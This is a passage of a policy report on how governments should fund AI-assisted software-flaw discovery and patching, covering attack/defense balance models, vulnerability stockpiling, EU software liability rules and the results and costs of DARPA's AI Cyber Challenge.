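One reason, in his account, is that an attacker can use one investment against many victims, especially when they run the same software. In one set of simulations he cites, failures became far more likely to cascade once a single exploitable flaw was present in 43 percent of machines, and the most popular software runs on well over that share. The 2021 flaw in log4j, a small open-source component that records a program's activity, affected hundreds of millions of devices. In the SolarWinds case, one intrusion into a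 software supplier directly affected 18,000 companies.

Well-resourced organizations may be able to find and patch every copy of software like log4j. But they depend on suppliers and customers who can't, so late fixes elsewhere still put them at risk. Healey gives Windows Update as an example of the shared defenses he favors, because it patches huge numbers of machines without each owner having to organize the work.

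His argument covers the decades up to 2021. By 2025, Healey and Jain thought defenders might finally be gaining the advantage. Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, quotes a more guarded summary of the same project, in which rising costs have driven out weaker attackers and left "perhaps fewer but fiercer predators." Cheap AI could allow weaker attackers to return.

### When finding flaws does harm

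If installing patches is the slowest step, paying only to find flaws could make things worse, because attackers can also learn from the resulting patches. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that a "discovery boom" could create systemic risk. It expects hospitals and public utilities to have the most trouble keeping up, because patching disrupts their work.

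Lohn and Jackson examine the danger by modeling how fast searchers find new flaws. The rate is R = C × t^(−α), where t is the number of weeks spent searching, C sets the starting speed, and α sets how quickly discoveries slow down. A simple fuzzer, with an α of about 3, starts fast, but in their example it would find only about 43 flaws however long it ran. People who report flaws for rewards have a collective α of about 0.4. They start more slowly but find about 100 flaws in the first year and more than 400 within ten years.

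If α is above 1, a faster tool finds its flaws sooner, perhaps before the software is released, and then runs out. A faster tool gives defenders more repair work every year if α is below 1. Lohn and Jackson therefore advised funders to prefer faster tools over more creative ones, which they warned might do more harm than good. Today's AI models look more like creative tools. The advice would be wrong if Chauvin is right that these models already find most of the severe flaws in the code they search, since even a creative searcher eventually runs out of flaws. Lohn and Jackson granted that the real supply can't be infinite, but in 2022 they saw no sign that human searchers were close to exhausting it.

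Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models how an organization's backlog grows and its triage worsens once findings arrive faster than staff can repair them. In his formula, triage quality can drop by half when twice as many findings arrive as staff can check, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. He also distinguishes a one-time wave of old flaws, which a temporary increase in staff could clear, from the steady flow that new code creates.

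Faghani then simulated a network of 260 systems in which AI had made discovery eight times faster. When he doubled repair capacity, a measure of how far break-ins spread fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent, which makes it harder for an intruder to move around, lowered it only to 0.79. Doing both lowered it to 0.55. His summary suggests that weakening connections can work better than faster repair, but faster repair worked better in these simulations. The networks were invented, and he did not fit the model to data from real organizations.

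*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* offers a rule for dividing a fixed budget between finding and patching. If b is the total capacity that the money buys and γ is the rate at which new flaws appear, the best split is:

finding = (b − γ) / 2  
patching = (b + γ) / 2

With ten units of capacity and new flaws appearing at a rate of two, four units should go to finding flaws and six to patching them. The faster programmers create flaws, the more should go to patching. This rule assumes that a given amount of money speeds up finding and patching equally. If patching costs more to speed up, as Lohn and Jackson's data suggest, it should get an even larger share of the money.

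None of these writers wants governments to stop paying for cyber defense. Murphy and Stone suggest paying for security audits at small organizations and for technology that lets software vendors patch customers' systems faster. They would also let people sue companies that lose their data through carelessness. Withers wants research agencies to fund tools that rewrite old code in safer programming languages, and tools that prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. Both kinds of tool would remove flaws before anyone has to install a patch. Lohn's recent advice puts less weight on patching. Ji and Lohn urge governments to measure how exposed they are, test how their systems hold up under attack, and shorten recovery times.

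### Whether attackers would find the same flaws anyway

The usual reply is that attackers have AI too. If they would have found a flaw on their own, a defender who finds it first reveals nothing they wouldn't have learned anyway, and gains time to prepare a patch.

Two quantities decide who is right about a particular flaw. Let Z be the number of days attackers could use it in secret before anybody noticed, and L the average number of days owners take to install a patch. If attackers find the flaw first, each machine is open for about Z + L days. If defenders find it first and attackers can turn the patch into an exploit at once, each machine is open for about L days. Let q be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw without help. Searching for it reduces expected exposure only if:

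q > L / (Z + L)

Suppose attackers could use the flaw in the invented file-opening library for a year before anyone noticed. In Lohn and Jackson's model, owners take an average of 144 days to install a patch. At that speed, funding the search would help defenders on balance only if attackers had more than a 28 percent chance of finding the flaw themselves. If owners installed patches five times faster, that threshold would fall to 7 percent.

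The calculation is too favorable to the search in one way. A gang with a secret exploit may use it sparingly to avoid notice, while a public patch reveals the flaw to every gang at once. That makes a day of exposure after the patch more dangerous than a day before it, and raises the chance needed. The calculation is also too unfavorable to the search in another way, since many attackers will ignore the patch or take a while to build an exploit.

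*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) collects industry figures on how intruders get in. Verizon found that intruders exploited a flaw in 20 percent of breaches, and Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, found 33 percent. Google counted only 90 zero-days in use in 2025. Known flaws and late patches remain central to attacks, so cheaper discovery does not directly lead to more of them. But the same evidence supports spending on faster repair, where defenders are losing now.

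Defenders can also fall behind in finding flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* gives a numerical example in which AI speeds up both sides by the same factor. Patching keeps pace, but attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, and a few flaws that stay hidden for a long time push the expected number of attacks up without limit. A government that stopped funding discovery could therefore fall behind there even as it improved patching.

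The pessimists are right only if attackers are unlikely to find most of these flaws alone, and owners stay slow to patch while exploits become nearly instant. For the optimists to be right, either attackers must be finding the same flaws or patches must reach machines within days. A large defensive lead makes the pessimists' first condition more likely, because if only defenders have the strongest model, attackers are less likely to find the same flaws themselves and learn more from each patch.

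The answer may also differ by type of machine. L is very small for a phone that updates itself overnight, so almost any search is worth paying for. L is infinite for a medical device that nobody can update, and publishing its flaws helps only the owners who can disconnect it.

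## The view that public money is a weak or conflicted tool

The optimists and pessimists disagree about what governments should buy, but both expect the right purchase to help defenders. Other writers doubt this, some arguing there is no single balance to tilt and others that public money might only replace what companies would spend anyway. Governments also have mixed motives, because they collect software flaws for their own spying and attacks while paying people to fix them.

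### Many balances instead of one

Many officials believe that cyberspace favors attackers, and some use that belief to argue for more offensive operations. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that any measure of the balance must include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost. Her Belfer Center brief summarizing the article, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, defines the balance as the benefit of attacking minus its cost, compared with the benefit of defending minus its cost.

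This changes the result for the invented hospital. Suppose the gang hopes for a $300,000 ransom. Without the publicly funded patching tool, an even chance of success costs $50,000, so the gang makes $100,000 on average. With the tool, the same chance costs $220,000 and the gang loses $70,000 on average, so it has reason to choose another target. A foreign intelligence service that values one patient's records at $2 million would still gain $780,000 on average. The public program could therefore stop the gang but make no difference to the spies.

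Slayton's other main factor is organizational skill. In her view, attackers seem to have the advantage mostly because their goals are simple and defenders manage their systems badly. Attackers lose much of this advantage when they try to damage machinery, because that requires knowledge engineers often pass on without writing it down.

Her test case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, mostly for intelligence work, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. But both sides valued that program at far more than they spent, so the high cost did not deter the attack.

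Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, agrees with Slayton that serious attacks are difficult and expensive, but objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. He also asks how anyone could sort cyber weapons into offensive and defensive ones. He thinks Slayton's most useful point is that skilled people matter, and he thinks researchers should study this much more closely.

If she is right about skill, a grant for tools may do little for an organization that, like Equifax in 2017, has no accurate list of its own systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the argument to advanced AI. It points out that the costs of building a capable organization fall unevenly, so the balance would shift toward attackers if AI cut their costs faster than defenders'. But governments can also pay for skill, by training staff or by funding services that many small organizations share.

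*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt that there is one balance. Lohn collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about what makes cyber conflict distinctive, then asked how AI might change each of them. He found 44 possible effects, which he sorted into five groups. CSET bases its conclusion that the question has no single answer on this analysis.

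| Group | Effects | One that could help defenders | One that could help attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digital ecosystem | 11 | More devices work without a network connection | Programmers produce more code to protect |
| Preparing systems before an attack | 10 | Administrators test updates faster | Attackers find more flaws that are hard to patch |
| Tactics during an attack | 8 | Defenders inspect more alerts | Attackers launch more attacks at once |
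| Incentives and opportunities | 4 | Investigators connect scattered clues to a culprit | Less skilled people can attack |
| Strategy and crises | 11 | Leaders predict a rival's response better | Many attempts make one success more certain |

Some effects could help either side. For example, AI might write more secure or less secure code. Lohn calls his judgments preliminary and doesn't estimate the size of any effect, so his list can't show which side gains overall. He also notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million.

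But Lohn thinks it is probably not very useful to decide which side has the advantage, because the goal is to help defenders either way. A funder can follow this advice without adding up 44 effects. It only has to judge which side a particular project helps, and for some projects that is fairly clear. Lohn says that rewriting code to remove flaws, requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting who can open which files have no offensive use. He also expects AI to improve the security of small organizations and open-source projects more than that of large companies, which already have skilled teams.

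The lack of a single measure makes it harder to check whether a program worked. Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026) reported that nobody had checked the results of the EU's spending.

### What companies already pay for

AI companies and software vendors have promised large sums for cybersecurity since early 2026. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in security grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its model and $4 million in donations. OpenAI followed in June with Patch the Planet, which Moon (2026) describes as part of the company's wider cybersecurity program.

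The largest sum is the $5 billion behind Lightwell, a project that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts it among at least five efforts that companies and foundations announced between May and July to repair open-source flaws. Another is Akrites, a Linux Foundation project whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and JPMorganChase.

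A government may get little for its money if it pays for work a company would have funded anyway. Suppose it offers $200,000 to find and fix flaws in the invented file-opening library. If the phone maker had planned to spend $150,000 on this and now cancels, the public has bought only $50,000 of extra work. Economists call this crowding out. It is hard to measure because nobody outside a company sees the plans it drops.

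The reply is that companies mostly pay to protect their own customers. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission was to meet the needs of the company's business customers, whose versions of open-source packages are at risk now. Lightwell's $5 billion is 400 times the grants that the seven companies gave through the Linux Foundation. Some companies also pay to find flaws they cannot repair. The security chief of the software company Chainguard said that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix." Akrites' launch letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, states that discovery is rapidly outpacing maintainers' capacity to patch.

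*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) conjectures that companies will spend too much on their own defenses and too little on comparing warning signs with one another, which would help them all. If attackers choose the most rewarding target, each company gains by being harder to attack than its neighbors, but this mostly moves the attack to someone else. The paper's model does not prove the conjecture for many defenders at once.

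The programming language PHP is a clearer example. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) reports that PHP powers nearly 70 percent of websites and that a small number of volunteers maintain it in their free time. Many sites went down in October 2026 when serious flaws in PHP came to light, several months after the industry efforts began. The problem is much wider than PHP. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid people. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a warning from computer scientists that AI coding tools create more review work for projects without reliable funding.

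These cases show that private money leaves gaps, but they don't show that governments should fill all of them. Quintin himself asks corporations to provide the money and people, though it is doubtful that they will. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes an interview with Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, who said, "I worry that people will just not care enough."

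A funder can reduce crowding out by choosing work that no customer is paying for. This usually includes volunteers' time to review reports and repair a widely used library, but not another search for flaws in a large vendor's product. The funder could also require companies that use a library to match the public's contribution.

### Governments that keep flaws

A government that pays to fix software flaws may also have reasons to leave some open. If its spies find a flaw in a widely used program, they can report it to protect the country's own computers or keep it secret to use against a rival. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this choice as a game between two states whose computers run the same software.

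One state finds the flaw first, and the other may find it later. Each must choose whether to share it with the vendor or stockpile it, without knowing whether the other already has it. If either state shares the flaw, the vendor fixes it at once for everybody and both states score 0. A state that alone holds the flaw gains 1, and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, the gains and losses cancel out. But whenever the flaw stays open, criminals may use it too, so both states also lose an amount δ between 0 and 1.

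For two equally skilled states, the average scores in the original version of the game are:

| This state | Its rival | Score if δ is 0.1 | Score if δ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 0 | 0 |
| Stockpiles | Shares | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Shares | Stockpiles | −0.275 | −0.375 |
| Stockpiles | Stockpiles | −0.1 | −0.5 |

When crime costs little, each state does better to stockpile secret flaws than to share them, whatever its rival does. Both then score −0.1, although both would score 0 if they shared. When crime costs more than a third of what a secret flaw is worth, a state does better to share if its rival stockpiles, but still does better to stockpile if it expects its rival to share. Mutual sharing is therefore stable only if δ reaches 1. When the states differ in skill, the weaker one is more likely to share.

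In a second game, the states attack with the flaws they keep. A state that expects to strike before its rival always chooses to attack, however skilled the rival is, and mutual defense is never stable.

The result depends heavily on how often two parties find the same flaw. Moore and colleagues tested this by adding a separate rediscovery rate, r. In their stockpiling game, two equally skilled states both stockpile if:

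δ ≤ (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Moore and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft flaws from 2002 to 2004 in which a second party found about 8 percent before they became public. At that rate, both states stockpile unless δ is above about 0.85. If the rate were 90 percent, both would stockpile only when δ was below about 0.05.

AI may be raising the rate at which different people find the same flaw, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it might. Poireault reports that in May 2026 Linux founder Linus Torvalds complained that researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. This is only suggestive, since rival states may use different tools. But if rival states also find the same flaws, a secret flaw will lose its value sooner, and governments will have less reason to keep it secret. However, Lohn warns that attackers who expect to lose a flaw soon may hurry to use it.

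Real patches take time to write and install, so sharing protects a country less than the game assumes. The game also includes only two countries, and every attack in it succeeds. Still, it shows why a government might keep software flaws secret even when everyone would be safer if all governments shared them.

The United States has a formal procedure for this decision, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a flaw nobody else knows about submits it to a review board. The board includes the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and Defense and the CIA. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic spying agency, runs the secretariat. The members weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations against how widely people use the product, how likely others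 are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do. They also consider relations with companies and allies, and they vote if they can't agree.

The charter states that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, and each year the board reviews every flaw it has kept secret. But agencies buy some flaws, and agreements with foreign or private partners can restrict what the government discloses. The *Washington Post* reported in 2013 that a leaked intelligence budget set aside $25.1 million that year for such purchases. That is twice the total of the Linux Foundation's 2026 grants. Government buying also makes rising zero-day prices, one of Healey and Jain's signs of progress, less reliable, because it can raise prices even if software is no safer.

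The published figures suggest that the government discloses most of the flaws it reviews, but they are incomplete. In 2015, the NSA said it had historically released more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but it did not publish the number it kept.

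Even one software flaw that an agency keeps secret can do great damage. The 2017 WannaCry attack used an NSA exploit that unknown people had stolen and posted online, though slow patching was also to blame.

The same conflict could weaken newer public programs. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, which is to include a clearinghouse for reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Poireault lists the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, among the agencies that should take part, alongside CISA and the Treasury. People who report flaws therefore have reason to ask who can read their reports before a patch exists. Barring any offensive use of the reports would help, as would giving control of them to a civilian agency.

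In her brief, Slayton argues that governments can stay ready for offense without stockpiles, because attackers and defenders need very similar skills and staff can practice by breaking into their own country's systems with permission. She warns that secret stockpiles leave critical infrastructure open to attack. Her argument holds for skills, but practicing on domestic systems doesn't give a spy agency access to a foreign network, which is often what the agency wants.

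### Offensive and defensive budgets

Official budgets give only a rough idea of how much governments spend on cyber offense and defense. For fiscal year 2025, the White House asked Congress for about $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian departments, including $3 billion for CISA. The Pentagon asked for another $14.5 billion for cyberspace activities, about half of it for cybersecurity and most of the rest for "cyberspace operations," which covers both attack and defense. By these figures, defense gets more money than offense.

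This comparison has two problems. The United States publishes only totals for its intelligence spending, which hides much of the money for offensive work. Most of the defensive money protects the government's own networks, which does little for a hospital or a volunteer project.

Recent US budget choices have favored offense. Congress's July 2025 budget law included $1 billion, available over several years, for offensive cyber operations by Indo-Pacific Command. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the government's main civilian cyber defense agency, by $491 million, about a sixth. A government that makes these choices may not keep up a defensive program for long, though they don't show that defensive spending fails.

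### Duties instead of subsidies

Some critics compare insecure software to pollution and would make companies pay for the harm it does, instead of using taxes to repair it. A company that sells records software to a hospital saves money by delaying an update, while the hospital bears the risk. A subsidy doesn't change this incentive, but a legal duty does. Murphy and Stone's proposal to let people sue careless companies follows the same logic, as does the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which proposed making software makers liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. Congress passed no such law while the Biden administration was in office.

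The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which sets security requirements for almost all products sold in the EU that contain software or connect to a network. Under the act, the company that sells the record system would have to check the components it uses and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. If it found the flaw in the file-opening library, it would have to tell the two volunteers and share any fix it had written. If it learned that attackers were using a flaw in its product, it would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

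Volunteers who don't sell their software are exempt from the act, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. This spares the two maintainers from fines, but it also means the act cannot make anyone maintain a library that no company uses in a product. More reports from companies could add to the volunteers' work unless they include fixes.

The EU also revised its product liability rules in 2024 to explicitly cover software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put them into national law. The rules let people claim compensation for harm from a defective product, including one that lacked a necessary security update. A patient injured by a failed system could sue, but the hospital could not claim for its own losses because the rules protect only individuals.

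It is too early to know what these laws achieve. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties start on September 11, 2026, and most of its other duties start on December 11, 2027. The closest evidence comes from older studies of outside pressure on companies. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) found that making a flaw public raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that US state laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has been stolen reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 percent on average.

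The first result suggests that vendors can move faster when they face consequences for delay, and the second suggests that a modest duty brings a modest benefit. Neither study tested liability, and both predate the use of AI to find flaws. Duties also work slowly. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements won't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially changes the product. Old hospital equipment will therefore stay outside most of these rules for years, and someone will still have to pay to replace or protect it.

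## What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge measured

Making software flaws easier to find helps defenders only if the flaws also become easier to fix. The largest publicly funded test of whether software can both find and fix flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build a cyber reasoning system, software that finds flaws and writes patches without human help. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* attributes the health research agency's decision to join as a partner in March 2024 to a sharp rise in ransomware attacks on hospitals. ARPA-H committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the technology into use.

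In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems attacked one another while patching their own software. That software consisted of simplified programs on an operating system built for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source code, and its systems did not attack one another.

### How the contest worked

Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut the field to seven. Each finalist received $2 million and a year to improve its system. DARPA (2024) made the money conditional on the teams publishing their systems as open-source software after the final.

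The final began in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could intervene in the systems. Each team had $85,000 for rented computing and $50,000 for commercial AI models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, based on the organizers' database and the teams' code. Several of these researchers had competed in the final or helped to run it, which gave them unusual access but also some stake in the contest's reputation.

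The organizers copied 24 open-source projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and several health-care programs, and planted 63 flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones without repeating them, so that AI models could not reproduce answers from their training data. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in some tasks, and six hours in others to check a recent code change, as a maintainer might before accepting a contribution. The systems reached the code through harnesses, small test programs that feed input to one part of a project.

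A system earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and up to 6 points for a patch. It earned up to 1 point for correctly judging a report from a code-scanning tool, since some were false. All these values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Correctly linking a proof to its patch added half of their combined value. A system that immediately proved a flaw, patched it and linked the two earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, compared with 2 for the proof alone.

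The organizers then multiplied each task's score by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of a system's submissions that they judged accurate:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost none of its score. One that was right 50 percent of the time lost 6 percent, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. The scoring let teams experiment but penalized those that submitted large numbers of guesses.

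To count, a patch had to stop every known proof of the flaw, including proofs from rival teams. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a team could therefore lower a competitor's accuracy by finding an input that got past its patch. This was the closest the contest came to having an opponent.

### What the systems found and fixed

Published percentages for the final disagree because the organizers corrected the number of planted flaws. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, published on the day of the awards, gave results out of 70 flaws, and Axios and other outlets repeated them. The organizers later found that there had been only 63, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) includes the correction. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change.

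| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The 68 percent is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of those "identified." The systems patched 80 percent of the flaws they found, up from 68 percent in the semifinal, so most of the improvement between the two rounds came from finding more flaws. The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

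Some of the improvement may come from differences between the rounds. The semifinal used only five projects, ran the systems under tighter technical limits, and accepted a patch only for a flaw that the same system had proved. By the final, the teams also had better AI models and $2 million each.

The percentages also pool the work of all seven teams, and no hospital or volunteer project would run seven systems at once. Zhang and colleagues' records allow a comparison of the individual teams:

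| Team | Flaws found | Patches accepted | Share of patches accepted | Spending in the final | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 84% | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 79% | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 32% | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 23% | $75,400 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 75% | $39,800 | 105.0 |
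| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 | 9.6 |

The team totals appear to include both planted and real flaws, since the fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, counts six real ones among its 28. Team Atlanta's winning system found at most 68 percent of the 63 planted flaws and patched at most 49 percent, and these upper limits assume that every flaw it found was planted.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and three counts of these have been published. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, before a security firm hired to check the findings had finished. The maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in the meantime, and DARPA said the teams had supplied patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, using the complete records, count 25 flaws in ten projects and 12 patches. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that the security firm reproduced 27. The gap between 25 and 27 may come from different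 ways of grouping crashes with a common cause.

Not all of these count as security flaws. In 14 of the 25, a Java program ran out of memory or a similar resource when given a bad file. That can stop a service, but it does not give an attacker control. One affected project, Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect such errors and doesn't treat them as security problems. Woeste adds that some projects had fixed their flaws before the reports arrived, and that OSS-Fuzz had already found one that its project had left unfixed. The 27 are real bugs, but fewer than 27 were both new and dangerous.

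### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues say this was mostly because its system kept running. The organizers released tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of computing resources and crashed. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner, but a bug in the part that submitted patches left it with three patches.

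Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, because it lost 16.3 points for wrong or redundant submissions. Before penalties, it had scored more points than Trail of Bits. Second prize was $3 million and third was $1.5 million.

To see how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried standard techniques on them. An ordinary fuzzer with up to six hours per attempt found 34 of the 63, including 75 percent of the flaws in C, where memory mistakes are common, but only 17 percent of those in Java. Two simple AI agents patched 31 and 33 flaws when given a working proof of each flaw. These conditions were easier than the contest's, because the fuzzer ran only on harnesses that led to a flaw and the agents didn't have to find the flaws themselves. The researchers still conclude that a system that applied such basic methods reliably under contest conditions would have finished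 in the top three.

AI's contribution is clearest in the 22 flaws that the seven systems together found and the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Many required input in a complicated format or input that met several conditions at once. Random changes rarely produce such input, but a model can work it out by reading the code. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that asked the system to check a recent code change.

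Some failures had little to do with AI. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses that together fill about 21 gigabytes, and building it exhausted some systems' disks or memory. Other systems discarded valid proofs because they tested each one only once, while the organizers ran each one 100 times. The contest measured engineering at least as much as the ability to understand code. Engineering matters in a tool meant for daily use, but its influence makes the scores a poor guide to what the underlying AI models could do.

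### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

A program can check automatically whether a patch compiles, whether it stops the known proof of vulnerability from working and whether the project's own tests still pass. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), who built the winning team's patching system, call such a patch "plausible" in *PatchIsland* if it passes all three checks. It may still be wrong. Deleting the crashing function, for example, stops the crash and may pass the tests if none of them covers that function. The organizers therefore reviewed patches by hand after the contest.

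Of the seven teams' 202 patches that counted toward accuracy, 99 were accepted. The 103 failures overstate the share of bad repairs, because a second patch for a flaw that the same team had already fixed also counted as a failure. The teams Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain lost most of their accuracy in bursts of rejected patches on one or two tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' test of the two simple agents gives a cleaner measure. Two reviewers working separately found that 46 (42 percent) of the 110 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without removing its cause. Others fixed only one path to the flaw, or changed what the program did, such as by making an image library show the wrong colors along the edges of pictures. A few introduced new bugs. The review took two person-weeks.

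The better systems made fewer such mistakes. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, had no patch rejected, though it submitted only 11. Kim and colleagues' system wrote a patch for a real flaw in PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, identical to the one the library's maintainers adopted.

Newer models still write faulty patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet began testing two leading models in May 2026 on six real flaws, all serious and complex. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the program's behavior otherwise unchanged. Few patches met that standard, and the researchers recommend close supervision by engineers who know the code. The sample was small and deliberately hard, so the result doesn't give a failure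 rate for ordinary repairs.

### What planted flaws and prepared tests leave out

Because the organizers planted the flaws, they knew the total and could calculate the share that the systems found. Nobody can do this for a real program, whose total number of flaws is unknown. The 86 percent is therefore one of the few direct measurements of the share of flaws that a searcher finds, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depends on, though it covers only the kinds of flaws that the organizers chose.

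The organizers made some of the flaws easy on purpose. They included several simple ones in large projects to test whether systems could patch flaws and recognize duplicates, and a few others were artificial backdoors that a system only had to delete. None of the flaws involved weak passwords, badly configured servers or websites that show one customer's data to another, all of which attackers use. The contest also covered only C and Java.

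The harnesses were a bigger help. Each one gave a system an entry point into a particular part of a project, and a flaw counted only if input could reach it through that entry point. Five further tasks came without harnesses and did not affect the score. Outside the contest, many projects have few harnesses or none, and somebody has to write them before such a system can search the rest of the code.

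The organizers also decided which findings were valid, removed duplicates and judged the patches, work that maintainers normally do after receiving a report. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams have since had to change their systems to produce reports that people can read easily, because the contest's scoring software needed only data.

### What the contest cost

DARPA's most quoted cost figure is $152. Carney's slides define it as the average cost of one successful task, where a task could be a proof, a patch, a judgment of a scanning report or a correct link between them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* wrongly reported it as the cost of finding and patching one vulnerability.

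Total spending in the final was $359,000, according to the slides. At $152 per success, that would mean about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' tables show only about 430 submissions that the organizers judged accurate. Repeated proofs probably explain the difference, since the teams submitted 2,519 proofs for fewer than 100 flaws. Spending per accepted patch, including money spent on failed searches, is a more useful figure. It was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta.

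None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems. DARPA gave $14 million to the seven semifinal winners and $8.5 million to the top three finalists, and it put total prizes at $29.5 million. Woeste puts the total at $30.5 million. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, lists another $250,000 per team in computing and AI credits for development, including $50,000 each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The organizers' own costs are additional.

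| What the money covers | Amount | Divided by | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and AI use in the final | $359,000 | about 2,360 successful tasks | $152 |
| Computing and AI use in the final | $359,000 | 43 planted flaws patched | $8,300 |
| All prizes | $29.5 million | 43 planted flaws patched | $686,000 |

The last row, read alone, is as misleading as the first. DARPA was paying for reusable systems, and the cost per flaw falls each time someone uses them again. Whether the program was worth $30 million therefore depends mostly on how much people used the systems afterward.

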